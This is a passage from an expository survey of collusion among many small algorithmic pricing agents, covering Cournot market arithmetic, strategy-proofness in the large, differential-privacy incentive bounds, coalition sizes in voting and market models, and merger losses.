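# Collusion Among Many Small Algorithmic Agents

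## Market power and why size removes it

The problem of collusion among many small algorithmic agents concerns markets where software sets prices or quantities for many sellers, each too small to move the price much on its own. Economists have mostly studied collusion among a few big firms, which can watch one another and whose separate decisions visibly affect the price. Small sellers seemed harmless by comparison, for reasons explained by theory dating back to 1838. Pricing software has reopened the question, because agents that run the same code or take advice from the same vendor may act together even though none of them can move the price much alone. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon, and an industry of vendors has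 since grown up around such programs.

*Market power* is the ability to profitably keep price away from its competitive level. A monopolist has it because, up to a point, raising the price brings in more extra income from the buyers who stay than it loses from those who leave. A farmer with one field of wheat has practically none, because buyers can get the same wheat from other farmers. Such a farmer is a *price taker*, an agent that treats the market price as unaffected by its own action. Price taking is an approximation, and Osborne gives the usual defence of it in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, which is that a change in one firm's output hardly alters the price in a market with many similar firms. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot stated the same condition in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), where competition reaches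 its limit when removing any single producer's output would not appreciably change the price. In modern terms, each of those producers is a *negligible agent*, one whose effect on the market outcome goes to zero as the market grows.

A price is too high only relative to a competitive level. The usual benchmark is the *static Nash price*, at which no seller gains by changing only its own action in a single round. The *joint-monopoly price* maximises the sellers' combined profit. Any price above the static Nash price is *supracompetitive*, whatever its cause.

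### A market with one hundred sellers

In Cournot's model sellers choose quantities, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose that *n* equal sellers produce a total output *Q*, that the price is *a* − *Q*, and that each unit costs *c* to make. A seller with output *q* then earns (*a* − *Q* − *c*)*q*. If it sells slightly more, it gains the margin *a* − *Q* − *c* on the extra output, but it also pushes down the price of everything it already sells, which costs it *q* per extra unit. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

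*a* − *Q* − *c* = *q*

So at the Nash price the margin equals one seller's output. Because the sellers are identical, *Q* = *nq*, and solving for *q* gives a margin of (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Each seller's profit is the square of this margin.

If the sellers instead chose total output together, they would maximise (*a* − *Q* − *c*)*Q*. They would produce (*a* − *c*)/2 in total, at a margin of (*a* − *c*)/2, however many they are. Each would earn (*a* − *c*)²/(4*n*).

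With *a* − *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, the Nash margin is 1/101, or 0.0099, and the joint-monopoly margin is 0.5. Each seller earns a profit of 0.000098 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.0025 under joint monopoly, about 25 times as much.

| Sellers | Nash margin | Nash profit per seller | Joint-monopoly profit per seller | Ratio of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.1111 | 0.1250 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 3.0 |
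| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.0025 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 250.5 |

As the number of sellers *n* increases down the table, the Nash margin falls almost to zero, while the ratio of collusive to Nash profit in the last column rises roughly as *n*/4. Two sellers who collude earn an eighth more than they would by competing, and a thousand would earn about 250 times as much. Each seller loses its market power as the group grows, but the group's total profit from collusion stays at (*a* − *c*)²/4.

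The example does not depend on identical costs. Daughety's *Cournot Competition* (2008) adds up the same condition over sellers with different unit costs and shows that total output depends only on the average cost, as long as every seller stays in business. The Nash price is still higher than the price that price takers would reach. A price taker ignores its own effect on price, which removes *q* from the right-hand side of the condition and makes price equal cost. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language-model sellers in Cournot markets, treats the two as separate benchmarks because the Nash outcome typically lies between price taking and monopoly. The gap between the Nash and price-taking prices is a third of *a* − *c* with two sellers and under one per cent of *a* − *c* with a hundred.

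Researchers usually report how far a group of sellers has got towards monopoly with a *collusion index*. In the version that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) use in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, it is the share of the available extra profit that sellers capture:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the static Nash profit and πᴹ the joint-monopoly profit, so 0 means Nash and 1 means monopoly. Variants of the index can give quite different numbers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use prices instead of profits. If the hundred sellers above settled on a price halfway between Nash and monopoly, the price version would be 0.5 and the profit version 0.75, because profit flattens out near its peak. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026)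 applies a profit index to the seller that earns least. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires some care.

### The two faces of smallness

When one small seller holds back output to raise the price, most of the benefit goes to the other sellers. Suppose the hundred sellers begin at the price-taking outcome, where each produces 0.01, price equals cost, and nobody makes a profit. A seller acting alone does best by halving its production, which raises the price by 0.005 and earns it 0.000025, a hundredth of what it would get under joint monopoly. If the sellers begin at the Nash price instead, a seller that halves its output loses a quarter of its profit, while each of the other 99 earns 50% more without changing its output.

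Once the price is high, each seller is instead tempted to expand its output. Under joint monopoly, each seller produces 0.005 at a margin of 0.5. If one seller doubles its output, the margin falls only to 0.495 and its profit nearly doubles, from 0.0025 to 0.00495. Cheating is attractive to a small seller because its extra output barely lowers the price it receives. With unlimited capacity, it could earn 0.064 by expanding about fiftyfold, to 0.2525, but it would no longer be small, and the others' profits would fall by almost half.

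Many of the simulations in this field use Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose prices rather than quantities. If the goods are identical and buyers all go to the cheapest seller, the incentive to undercut is even stronger, because a seller with enough capacity can take the whole market by pricing slightly below the monopoly price.

Cournot described both forces using the example of two owners of mineral springs. Together they earn the most at the joint optimum, but either can gain for a while by leaving it, so "it can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement". His reasoning holds for a single round, but later theorists of repeated play disagreed that a formal engagement is necessary, since the prospect of punishment may keep sellers at the joint optimum without one.

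The result also holds well beyond linear demand and constant costs. In *Perfectly Competitive Markets as the Limits of Cournot Markets*, Novshek proves that as a sequence of Cournot markets approaches a market of infinitesimal firms, all the Cournot equilibria converge to the perfectly competitive one. The proof places almost no restriction on the firms' cost functions. Other theorems extend the idea from prices to truthful reporting. They concern strategy-proofness in the large, the property that an agent's expected gain from misreporting its preferences vanishes as the market grows.

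When products differ, adding sellers does not by itself drive price down to cost, because each seller keeps some customers who prefer its version. A common model is logit demand, in which buyers spread themselves over the products according to price and taste. The Nash margin is μ/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the seller's share of buyers and μ measures how much tastes differ. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues simulate, μ is 0.25 and unit cost is 1, so the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. As the number of sellers grows without limit, *s* goes to zero and the margin falls to 0.25, but no further. A negligible seller can thus charge a quarter above cost without colluding, which is a good reason to measure collusion from the static Nash price and not from cost. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*,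 likewise allows that competitive prices can exceed cost where firms have market power of their own.

### The negligibility argument

Put together, these results give a general reason not to worry about small agents. No agent can gain more than a trifle by trying to move the price, so each does about as well as it can by taking the price as given, and the market ends up close to the competitive outcome. The argument rests on four premises:

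1. Agents deviate singly. The theory asks what one agent gains by changing its action while all the others keep theirs.
2. Agents choose independently. Nothing ties one agent's choice to another's.
3. Agents do not condition on one another's past. What a seller did yesterday has no bearing on how its rivals treat it today.
4. Each agent optimises against a market it takes as given. It finds its best action, or something near it, while treating the behaviour of the rest as fixed.

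Cournot stated explicitly that his sellers must act independently. Of the two spring owners he wrote, "We say each independently, and this restriction is very essential", and he added that an agreement would leave consumers facing a monopoly. But independence can fail without an agreement, for example when a hundred sellers follow recommendations from one program. They need not form a coalition or even know of each other. A coalition breaks the premise that only one seller deviates at a time. If all hundred sellers cut output from 0.0099 to 0.005 together, each earns 25 times as much, a gain that can't be found by changing one seller's output while holding the others fixed.

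Memory matters because it can make cheating unprofitable. A seller that doubles its output under joint monopoly gains 0.00245 in that round, but if its rivals respond by returning to Nash output, it gives up almost as much, 0.0024, in every later round. The theory also assumes that agents optimise, meaning that they find a profitable deviation when there is one. A learning program that has stopped experimenting, or has drawn the wrong lesson from its experiments, may keep its price high because it has never found out what a lower one would earn.

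The arithmetic of the hundred sellers is undisputed, but it is uncertain how often markets full of software agents satisfy its premises. The following sections test each premise.

### High prices and collusion

A high price alone is not enough to identify which premise has failed. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby a government to impose a price floor and so get supracompetitive prices without colluding. Harrington reserves the word "collusion" for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. *Tacit collusion* is collusion without communication, in which supracompetitive prices persist because each seller expects its rivals to respond to a deviation.

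The literature on pricing software does not keep to this usage, and "algorithmic collusion" may mean either the prices or the strategy behind them. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, quote Harrington's definition but adopt a looser one that counts persistent supracompetitive outcomes as collusion if learning algorithms produce them without anyone having designed them to. The argument for the looser definition is that buyers pay the high price whatever causes it.

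Calvano and colleagues hold to the stricter meaning, partly for a practical reason. A firm would probably soon drop a program that charged high prices only because it had failed to optimise, but high prices that rest on sound strategies could last. They point to an earlier simulation in which Waltman and Kaymak put Q-learning sellers into a Cournot market. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The sellers cut output below the Nash level, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But short-sighted sellers with no memory cut output even further, and this was not tacit collusion, because they had no means of punishing anyone.

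Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, distinguish at least three phenomena called algorithmic collusion. Sellers may misjudge demand because they estimate it as if they had no rivals. Programs that can see past prices may learn to punish price cuts. Programs with no memory may also synchronize at high prices. The causes can differ even within one experiment. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of learning sellers and found that punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a seller could have gained by deviating, though typically only by hundredths of a per cent.

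When a market has many small sellers, the cause of high prices matters a great deal. Punishment requires rivals to notice a deviation, but if one seller among a hundred doubles its output, the margin falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, a change that ordinary swings in demand could easily hide. High prices that come from a shared error or a shared adviser do not depend on rivals noticing deviations. Evidence that punishment fails in large markets would therefore rule out only one cause of high prices.

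## Theorems on the vanishing influence of one agent

Novshek's theorem describes the price that a market approaches as its firms shrink. Related theorems bound how much one agent can gain by misrepresenting what it wants to buy or sell. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved one of the earliest in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*.

In an exchange economy, consumers arrive with goods and trade them. Each consumer announces how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, and the market settles on prices at which total demand equals total supply. An honest consumer announces its competitive demand, meaning the trades it would want if it had no effect on prices. A consumer can generally gain by misreporting, for example by understating its demand for a good to lower the price it pays. Postlewaite and Roberts showed that the most any one consumer can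 gain this way goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. This holds if the economy grows by replication, which adds exact copies of every consumer, or if the growing economies converge to one at which the *equilibrium price correspondence* is continuous.

That correspondence assigns to each economy the set of every price that would clear its markets. Continuity means that a slight change in the economy shifts this set only slightly. Without it, a tiny change in demand could eliminate an equilibrium price and make the market jump to a distant one, so a consumer with hardly any weight might move the price a long way by slightly changing its own demand.

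The lone seller that halved its output from the price-taking level in Cournot's market fits this pattern. If demand grows in proportion to the number of sellers *n*, it gains 1/*n* of what each seller would earn under joint monopoly. As *n* grows, this gain goes to zero, while the joint-monopoly profit per seller stays the same. However, the theorem covers only a seller that acts alone.

Without conditions on the market, even a lone agent may gain a lot from strategic behaviour. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) studies the factor by which an agent can multiply its utility this way. In Fisher markets, where buyers spend fixed budgets of money, fairly small constants bound this factor for several standard kinds of preferences, but no constant bounds it in general exchange economies. So the protection against manipulation comes from the size of the market and the way it grows,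 not from market-clearing prices alone.

Even if each agent has only a small incentive to misreport, many small misreports could add up and move the outcome away from the competitive one. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) credits Jackson and Manelli with showing that, under some regularity conditions, the equilibrium allocations of large markets are close to the competitive ones. Rustichini's *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* (1990) gives rates for double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. In a market of size *m*, traders misreport by order 1/*m*, and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/*m*², so doubling the market roughly halves the misreports and cuts the loss to about a quarter. These results describe a single round of trade, but Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* reaches a similar conclusion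 for repeated play unless firms have extraordinarily precise information.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

A mechanism is any rule that turns agents' reports into outcomes, such as an auction or a system for assigning pupils to schools. It is *strategy-proof* if an honest report is always best, whatever the other agents report and however large the market is. This requirement is severe because a mechanism fails it if even one agent can gain slightly by lying in a single configuration of preferences. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposed a weaker property for markets with many agents.

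In their model each of *n* agents has a type *t* from a finite set. The type determines the agent's utility *u*ₜ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's outcome depends only on its own report and on the distribution of everyone's reports. Write φₙ(*r*, *m*) for the lottery over outcomes that an agent faces when it reports *r* and the other *n* − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution *m*. The mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every *m* that gives each type a positive probability and for every ε > 0, there is a market size *n*₀ such that for all *n* ≥ *n*₀ and all types *t* and *r*

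*u*ₜ[φₙ(*t*, *m*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[φₙ(*r*, *m*)] − ε

This weakens strategy-proofness in two ways. An honest report only has to earn within ε of the best report's payoff, and only when the market is large enough. The agent also evaluates its report before it knows the others' reports, with only a belief about the distribution they are drawn from.

One agent's influence depends on whether it is assessed before or after the others' actions are known. Suppose 101 people each toss a fair coin and the majority side wins. Before the tosses, the chance that the other 100 coins will split evenly, so that one person's coin decides the result, is about 8%. With 10,001 people it is 0.8%. But if the others are already known to have split evenly, the remaining coin is certain to decide the result, however large the group. Azevedo and Budish use the first perspective in their definition, on the grounds that participants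 in a large market may have a sense of what others want but do not know their exact reports.

### Two auctions

Azevedo and Budish compare two ways of selling many identical items, such as government bonds. In both, each bidder reports a value per unit and a maximum quantity, and the units go to the highest bids. In a uniform-price auction all winners pay the same market-clearing price, while in a pay-as-bid auction each winner pays what it bid.

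Neither format is strategy-proof, but the uniform-price auction is strategy-proof in the large. As bidders multiply, the chance that any one bid determines the clearing price goes to zero, and a bidder that can't affect the price has no reason to misstate its value. The pay-as-bid auction is not strategy-proof even in the large. If bids are whole numbers and the clearing price is 6, a bidder that values each unit at 10 does better to bid 7, because it still wins its units and pays 7 instead of 10 for each. It only needs a good guess at the clearing price, not influence over it, and the gain is just as large with a million bidders as with a hundred. This is consistent with studies of government bond auctions, which, according to Azevedo and Budish, have found considerable shading of bids in pay-as-bid auctions but a negligible amount in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

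Their main sufficient condition for passing the test is *envy-freeness*, which means that no agent prefers another agent's outcome to its own. If an agent of type *t* reports *r* instead, its gain has two parts. The first is the gain from receiving what type *r* receives instead of what type *t* receives, with the overall distribution of reports held fixed. Envy-freeness makes this part zero or negative. The second comes from the agent's effect on the overall distribution, which fades as the market grows. The bound on the total gain therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it falls to about a tenth when the market is a hundred times larger. If the mechanism is envy-free only after allowing for a tie-breaking lottery, the rate is roughly 1/*n*^(1/4), and the bound falls only to about a third.

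Azevedo and Budish concede that one can seldom tell from such rates whether a market with a thousand participants is large, because the constants multiplying the rates can be big. Double auctions are an exception. Their paper cites a calculation in which six buyers and six sellers come within one per cent of full efficiency when each trader deals in one unit and values are uniformly distributed.

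### What the independence assumption leaves out

The inequality that defines strategy-proofness in the large changes one agent's report and holds fixed the distribution *m* from which the other reports are independently drawn. If many agents follow one program and the program changes its advice, *m* changes too, and the inequality does not limit how much they gain. For example, in a uniform-price auction where no single bidder can move the price, all the bidders together can still lower it by asking for fewer units.

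The theory allows some correlation among agents' reports. Azevedo and Budish consider an agent that is unsure which of several states the world is in, such as strong or weak demand, and believes that the others report independently within each state. The others' reports are then correlated because they all respond to the same state. Honesty remains approximately optimal because each state has a market size beyond which lying gains less than ε, and beyond the largest of these sizes this holds in every state.

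The argument needs some independent variation to remain within each state, and that variation has to include every type. Without it, a single bidder can change the price sharply however many bidders there are, as an example from Azevedo and Budish shows. A uniform-price auction offers exactly two units per bidder, and every bidder but one asks for two units at $100. If the last bidder does the same, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If the last bidder asks for only one unit, there is a unit to spare and the price falls to zero.

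A shared bidding program could produce such a situation. Suppose it sends all its users the same bid for two units, at either $100 or $200 per unit with equal probability. An outsider who values each unit at $200 and honestly asks for two gets a surplus of $200 when the others bid $100 and nothing when they bid $200, for an average of $100. If the outsider asks for only one unit, the price falls to zero in both cases and the surplus is $200. The gain of $100 does not shrink as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish regard such manipulations as unrealistic because they require extremely detailed information about how others will bid. That view is reasonable for human bidders but less secure where a bidder knows which program its rivals are running. There is also evidence, discussed later, that AI systems' choices are correlated even when they run separately.

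### A bound from differential privacy

Another approach drops the assumption about how others' reports arise and instead requires the mechanism to satisfy differential privacy, a standard first developed for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. A randomised mechanism is *ε-differentially private* if changing one agent's report changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), whatever the other agents report. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that differential privacy also gives each participant little reason to lie.

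The proof is short. Let *U* be an agent's expected utility, between 0 and 1, when it reports honestly, and let *V* be its expected utility when it lies. If no outcome becomes more than exp(ε) times as likely, the agent's expected utility cannot rise by more than that factor either. So for ε up to 1,

*V* ≤ exp(ε)*U* ≤ (1 + 2ε)*U* ≤ *U* + 2ε

and the lie gains at most 2ε. This is the form that Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, give in their survey. The University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, starts from *U* ≥ exp(−ε)*V* ≥ (1 − ε)*V* and gets the tighter bound ε. Since neither version assumes anything about the other reports, both hold when those reports are correlated or even identical. The bound also extends, in a weaker form, to groups of *k* agents.

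Ordinary markets do not automatically have this property. In the uniform-price auction above, one report moved the price from $100 to zero with certainty, so no finite factor bounds its effect on the probability of each price. A designer has to add randomness, and in a large market the relative loss from doing so is small. Pai and Roth's example is a seller of software with unlimited copies and *n* potential buyers, each of whom reports a value between 0 and 1. The seller picks a price at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε*R*/2), where *R* is the revenue that the price would bring in. Prices that earn more are much more likely, but one buyer's report changes *R* by at most 1 and so has little effect on the odds. With high probability, the seller's revenue falls short of what the best single price would earn by an amount of order (log *n*)/ε. If ε is 1/log *n*, the incentive to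 lie vanishes as *n* grows, and so does the proportion of revenue lost, as long as the best attainable revenue grows faster than (log *n*)².

A market can lack this protection even when each agent has very little effect on the others. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies a mediator that collects reports and recommends an action to each player, as a navigation app does for drivers. The paper calls a game λ-large if one player's action changes any other player's payoff by at most λ. Even when λ is tiny, one report can greatly change what the mediator recommends.

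Pai and Roth illustrate this with people choosing between the beach and the mountains, all of whom prefer company. Those who prefer the mountains get a payoff of 5 if everyone goes to the beach and 10 if everyone goes to the mountains. Either outcome is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to go elsewhere alone. Suppose the mediator sends everyone to whichever place the minority prefers. With 51 mountain lovers and 50 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover claims to prefer the beach, mountain lovers appear to be the minority, so everyone goes to the mountains and the liar's payoff doubles. The same would happen with a million people and a majority of one.

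Kearns and colleagues solve this by having the mediator compute its recommendations so that one player's report hardly affects what the others are told. Using the mediator and following its advice is then approximately an equilibrium in any large game where players can't lie to it. In congestion games, such as route choice, this holds even if players can lie. The approximation improves as players are added, and the result does not depend on how their types arise.

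Pai and Roth also report a drawback of differential privacy. If no single report has much effect on the outcome, every report is approximately optimal, including a false one, so agents have almost no incentive to be honest. The software seller can partly fix this by making reports binding, so that a buyer who overstates its value may have to pay more than the software is worth to it. Strategy-proofness in the large has a similar weakness in voting. Azevedo and Budish point out that any voting rule that treats voters alike satisfies it trivially, because one vote in a large electorate makes no difference to the outcome.

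### From each agent to all agents

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object to this whole family of guarantees. They study how to assign bundles of goods, such as university courses, without money. They argue that existing notions of honesty in large markets only bound each agent's individual gain from lying, and rely on the assumption that agents are content with approximately optimal play. Every agent might have a profitable lie worth slightly less than ε, and if even a small fraction of them lied, the outcome could be far from the predicted one.

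Azevedo and Budish offer a reason why agents might be honest. In a large enough market, the information and effort needed to work out a profitable lie outweigh what the lie can earn. The argument is weaker for software, which may be able to search for small gains with almost no effort. As the search gets easier, the market has to be larger before honesty is worthwhile.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger property, *uniform strategyproofness*, for mechanisms that use some randomness of their own. For every ε > 0 there must be a market size beyond which, whatever the agents' preferences and the supply of goods,

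Pr[no agent can do better by lying, whatever the others report] ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over the mechanism's random draw. "Do better" is meant in a demanding sense: for any given bundle on its list, an honest agent must be at least as likely as a lying one to get a bundle at least that good. Most draws then leave no agent with any gain from lying, whereas the earlier notions allow each agent a small gain all the time.

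Their mechanism achieves this by rounding. It gives each agent a random budget of tokens, counts how many agents report each type, and rounds each count up to the next point on a grid with spacing λ and a random starting position. It then computes prices from the rounded counts and gives each agent the best bundle its tokens can buy. A single lie changes a count by one, so it can affect prices only if some count is within 1 of a grid point. With τ types and λ = τ√*n*, the chance of this is at most 3/√*n*, or 3% with 10,000 agents. Otherwise no agent can change the prices, and each gets the best bundle its tokens can buy by reporting honestly.

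This guarantee makes the mechanism less accurate, because it computes prices for a population slightly different from the real one. The error becomes negligible as *n* grows, but the market may have to be very large. A type is a complete ranking of bundles, and five bundles already allow 120 rankings. With 10,000 agents, the grid points would then be 12,000 apart, which is more than the number of agents.

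Uniform strategyproofness covers all the agents at once, but it applies only to lies told one at a time. The rounding absorbs a change of one in a count. If λ agents switched together from one reported type to another, both counts would always move to new grid points, and the prices could change.

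## Coalitions of small agents

The bounds on what one agent can gain alone are a poor guide to the gains of a *coalition*, a set of agents that choose their actions jointly. At the Nash equilibrium of the hundred-seller market, the margin equals one seller's output. If one seller cuts its output by 10%, the margin rises by 10%, and the seller earns 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times its old profit, a loss of 1%. If all hundred cut output by 10%, the margin rises to 11 times its old level, and each earns 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 times its old profit.

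Nash output is each seller's best choice given what the others produce, so a small change in its own output hardly affects its profit. A cut by a fraction *x* costs the seller only *x*² of its profit, but it raises every other seller's profit by *x*. If *k* sellers make the same cut and the rest keep their output fixed, each of the *k* multiplies its profit by

(1 − *x*)(1 + *kx*) = 1 + (*k* − 1)*x* − *kx*²

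For a lone seller, the middle term is zero, so only the loss remains. With two sellers, the middle term outweighs the loss when the cut is small. Two sellers do best by jointly cutting their output by a quarter, which raises each one's profit by 12.5%. Ten sellers can triple their profits by cutting output together, and all hundred can reach the joint-monopoly profit.

These gains depend on the members not expanding again, despite their incentive to do so. They also depend on outsiders not reacting, which is a much stronger assumption for some markets than for others.

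### How many agents it takes

Differential privacy gives a bound for coalitions of any size, but the bound weakens as the coalition grows. When *k* agents change their reports, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), so together they multiply it by at most exp(*k*ε). By the same argument that limits a lone liar's gain to 2ε, each member gains at most about 2*k*ε, provided *k* is well below 1/ε. Pai and Roth contrast this with ordinary strategy-proof mechanisms, which in general offer no guarantee against collusion. The bound holds whatever the reason for the *k* changes, so it covers users of the same program as well as deliberate conspirators.

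However, this protection weakens quickly as more buyers collude. In the sale of software to *n* buyers, the seller could set ε at 1/log *n*, which is 0.072 for a million buyers. Utilities range from 0 to 1, so 2*k*ε exceeds the full range once seven buyers collude, or fourteen with the tighter version of the bound. Seven buyers in a million probably can't gain nearly that much, but privacy alone no longer rules it out. To hold the bound steady as *k* grows, the seller could shrink ε in proportion to 1/*k*, but the possible revenue loss then grows like *k* log *n*. Revenue can't exceed *n*, so protecting against collusion by a fixed share of a very large market makes the seller's revenue guarantee worthless.

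In elections, the critical size for a coalition is the square root of the number of voters. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) considers *n* voters who rank a fixed number of candidates. The voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, in which every ranking is possible, and every candidate has a real chance of winning. Earlier work had shown that under generalized scoring rules, which include almost all common voting rules, a coalition much smaller than √*n* can almost never change the result, while one much larger than √*n* can almost always elect any candidate it likes. The 2018 paper shows that the chance of success rises smoothly between these extremes.

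The square root appears because independent votes largely cancel out. With two evenly matched candidates and a million voters, the winner's lead is typically around 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2009) simulated three-candidate elections under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. When *m* colluders joined *n* voters who had already cast random vetoes, their chance of electing their favourite was close to 1 − (2/3)exp(−*m*/√*n*). For a million voters, this gives 33% with no colluders, 40% with 100, 75% with 1,000 and 97% with 3,000.

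The proven guarantee is far looser than this. For three candidates and uniformly random votes, the formula in Mossel and colleagues' theorem requires about 464√*n* colluders for a 95% chance of being able to elect any candidate. That is 464,000 of the million voters, whereas Walsh's curve reaches 95% at about 2,600. Some slack is expected because the theorem covers every rule that treats voters alike, but simulation is still needed to estimate how large a dangerous coalition is in practice.

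The √*n* threshold also applies only to elections that are nearly tied in expectation. If each of the million voters prefers the same candidate with probability 51%, the expected lead is 20,000 votes. About 10,000 voters would have to switch sides to overturn it, and this number grows in proportion to the electorate.

Colluders also have to work out how to vote. In Walsh's elections the votes had different weights, and the colluders had to divide their vetoes between the two candidates they wanted to lose. This problem is hard in the worst case, but Walsh's solver needed little search even for coalitions near the critical size. Hard cases appeared when the other votes were highly correlated, but adding a single random voter of similar weight made them easy again.

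Prices usually respond more gradually than election results. In a Cournot market of 10,000 sellers, √*n* is 100. If 100 sellers halve their output, the margin rises fiftyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.005, but is still only 1% of the joint-monopoly margin. To move the price a given fraction of the way to the monopoly level, a coalition needs a fixed share of the market, however many sellers there are.

A coalition can sometimes gain without moving prices, by trading among its members. If a shop sells one unit for $10 and two for $15, two customers who want one each can buy two together and split them. Each saves $2.50, however many other customers there are. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) calls a mechanism *multilaterally strategy-proof* if no finite group can gain by misreporting and then exchanging goods on the side. The paper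 studies a continuum economy, an idealised market with infinitely many agents, each of zero weight. A finite coalition also has zero weight, so its reports cannot change prices.

Hammond proves that linear prices are enough to give a mechanism this property. Each tradeable good then costs the same per unit however much an agent buys, and an agent's own report does not alter the budget rule it faces. Write *p* for the prices and *t*ᵢ for the goods that member *i* receives in the side trade, counting what it hands over as negative. If the member prefers its final bundle to what it would get honestly, that bundle must cost more than it could afford, or it would have chosen it already. It could afford what it had before the side trade, so the side trade must have positive value at market prices, *p*·*t*ᵢ > 0. This must hold for every member, but side trades only move goods within the group, so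 their values add up to zero and no such coalition can exist.

Under some further conditions, Hammond also proves a converse, that essentially only linear prices give this protection. The theorem covers a million colluders in an infinite market, but not a coalition of 1% of the agents, because a group that large would change the distribution of reports and therefore *p*.

Some rules withstand misreporting by coalitions of any size. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) discusses one such rule, top trading cycles, for exchanging houses without money. Each owner points to the owner of the house it likes best, owners in a closed loop take the houses they chose, and the remaining owners repeat the process. No group can misreport its preferences to help one member without hurting another. Members who trade in the first round already get their favourite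 houses, so a lie that hurts none of them must leave them with the same houses. The same reasoning applies to each later round. The rule has no price for a coalition to push up, and the guarantee does not cover side payments between members.

### Blocs that hold part of the market

Economists have also used continuum economies to study coalitions with a positive share of the market. Much of this work uses the *core*, the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on by trading only among its own members. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) proved that when every trader is infinitesimal, the core consists of exactly the competitive allocations.

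The core in Aumann's theorem allows any coalition to form, even one with half the market, but it also allows any part of a coalition to break away. If all the wheat farmers held out for a high price, some of them could leave with some of the buyers and trade at a lower one. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a bloc whose members are bound together.

Theorists represent such a bloc as a single large trader, called an *atom*. Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, found that the core still equals the set of competitive allocations in a market with small traders and two atoms of the same type. For a market with one atom, Shitovitz asked whether the large trader always does at least as well in the core as at the competitive equilibrium that is worst for it. Aumann's *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973) showed with three examples that it does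 not. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) showed that, when there is only one type of small trader, the large trader does at least that well if the core allocation treats all small traders equally or if they all have the same homogeneous preferences.

d’Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, describe a market in which a bloc gains nothing from its size. There are equal numbers of workers and capital owners, one worker and one capital owner together produce one unit of output, and doubling both doubles output. Imagine that 90% of the workers form a union that acts only as a whole. A non-union worker and a capital owner can always go off and produce one unit by themselves, so a core allocation must give them at least one unit between them. Total output is only one unit per pair, which leaves nothing extra for union members. They can earn no more than non-union workers,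 whose pay approaches the competitive wage as the market grows. The argument fails only when every worker has joined, because no non-union worker is left to make the rival offer.

The core is a doubtful guide to market power. Aumann thought his own examples showed that it fails to capture the power of a monopolist. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box*, instead let the monopolist choose how much to sell while the small traders take the price as given. This monopolist can't do worse than under competition, because it can always sell the competitive quantity. Busetto and colleagues also find that the core can overstate the monopolist's power. Whenever the monopolist does not simply behave as a price taker, some core allocation is better for it than its best choice of quantity. So a bloc's apparent power depends heavily on whether the model has it bargaining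 over allocations or selling into a market.

### When outsiders expand

In the Cournot market, whether a coalition gains depends mostly on how the outsiders react. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that a merger can reduce the combined profit of the firms that merge. Suppose *k* of the hundred sellers become one firm and the market settles at its new Nash equilibrium. There are now 101 − *k* firms, so the margin is 1/(102 − *k*) and each firm earns the square of that. The *k* members have to share one firm's profit, and they gain only if

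*k*(102 − *k*)² < 101² = 10,201

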